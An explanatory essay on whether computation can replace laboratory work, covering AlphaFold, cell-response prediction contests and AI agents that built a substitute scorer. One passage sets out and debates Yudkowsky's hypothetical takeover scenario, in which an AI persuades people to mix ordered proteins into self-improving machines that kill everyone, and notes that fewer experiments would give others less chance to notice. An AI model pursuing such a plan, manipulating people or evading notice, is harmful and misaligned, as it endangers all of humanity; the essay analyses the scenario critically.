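Protein structure prediction is the best-known case of computation replacing laboratory work. A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take months. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments could measure them. Its developers trained it on more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured and shared over about five decades, rather than relying on the laws of physics alone. Biologists can now skip many experiments because laboratories have already done many similar ones.

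Yudkowsky draws a more ambitious lesson from AlphaFold. In one of his scenarios, an AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins and persuades somebody to mix the products. The proteins form a microscopic factory, which builds better machines, which then kill everyone. Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and remarks that "one hears less of this" since AlphaFold 2. The passage is quoted in *Contra EY*, a critique that breaks the AI's plan into engineering steps.

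Critics of the scenario argue that nobody could design such machines without trial and error. Engineers can build some complicated products, such as circuit boards, correctly on the first attempt because they use components that others have thoroughly tested. No comparable catalogue of tested parts exists for nanomachines. If a design depends on 20 untested assumptions and each is 95% likely to be right, the chance that all 20 are right is about 36%.

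Defenders reply that a designer can choose parts for their predictability. Yudkowsky says the original claim was only that a superintelligence could find some special proteins that fold in easily predictable ways, not that it could predict every natural protein. The designer could then use simple rules to build larger machines from a small set of well-understood parts, much as a circuit designer works without simulating the physics of every transistor. Living cells also show that molecular machines can work.

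AlphaFold's success is a good reason not to declare a problem unsolvable. It is weaker evidence for nanomachines, because AlphaFold learned from a large archive of similar structures, and no such archive exists for machines that nobody has built. The argument about choosing predictable parts is better, but somebody would have to find out whether a suitable set exists and whether the parts still behave predictably when combined.

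People in this dispute also tend to confuse building something in one attempt with doing no experiments. An AI could test thousands of parts separately and then assemble a final machine that works the first time, as engineers do with a space probe. Even Yudkowsky's scenario uses outside laboratories, which could send back measurements. People worried about such a plan care about the number of tests because a long series of unusual experiments would take time and give others a chance to notice.

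### Predicting how cells respond

Cells are a harder case than protein shapes, because the same intervention can have different effects in different kinds of cell. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, runs a contest to test whether a model can replace Perturb-seq, an experiment in which researchers turn genes down and measure how the activity of other genes changes. In 2025, more than 1,200 teams received some results for human embryonic stem cells and had to predict the effects of turning down other genes in the same cells. Arc's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that models didn't consistently beat naive baselines across all measures. Almost all did worse than the baseline at predicting the exact activity of each gene, though they had improved at telling the effects of different genes apart.

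Other tests have produced similar results. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep learning models with deliberately simple methods, and none of the seven did better. But *VCBench* (2026) notes that measures tailored to the effects of specific interventions can show advantages of deep learning, and a review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out".

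Some of the disagreement comes from faulty scoring. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often copy a model's single prediction many times to match the number of real cells. A statistical test then treats the copies as independent evidence, so tiny predicted effects look significant. On one measure, the winning model changed in 86.7% of comparisons when the evaluators lengthened the list of genes they scored. When Panagopoulos and colleagues allowed for this problem, the best of eight methods was a random forest, a fairly simple technique that combines many decision trees. It used a database of what biologists already know about each gene, so much of its success also depended on past experiments.

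The 2026 contest was closer to replacing an experiment. Contestants saw six types of cell only in their normal state and had to predict what would happen when particular genes were turned down (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). A score of 0 meant doing no better than predicting the average response every time, and a score of 1 meant doing as well as a repeat of the real experiment. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a median score of 0.071 among 1,458 teams in the first phase.

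Wang and colleagues entered a model that AI agents had developed over a month with short daily messages from a human researcher. It scored 0.234 and came 123rd. On the three cell types reserved for the final test, it scored 0.220. It scored 0.78 at telling the effects of different genes apart, but only 0.10 at predicting how much the affected genes would change. A biologist could perhaps use such a model to decide which genes to test first, but would still need to run the tests.

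These scores come from current models, and a far more capable AI might get much more out of the same data. The agents' work shows one way to do so. They could submit only two entries a day for official scoring, so they built a substitute scorer from public data and used it to run 4,550 experiments. The scorer's first version gave scores that were about three times too high and correlated only weakly with the official ones (0.24).

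Comparing the two sets of scores helped the agents find the substitute's faults. One was that its cells had been measured in much more detail than the contest's, which made its data less noisy. When the agents randomly discarded some of the detail, the correlation rose to 0.88. They could then use the substitute for most of the testing, but they had needed official results to discover what was wrong with it.
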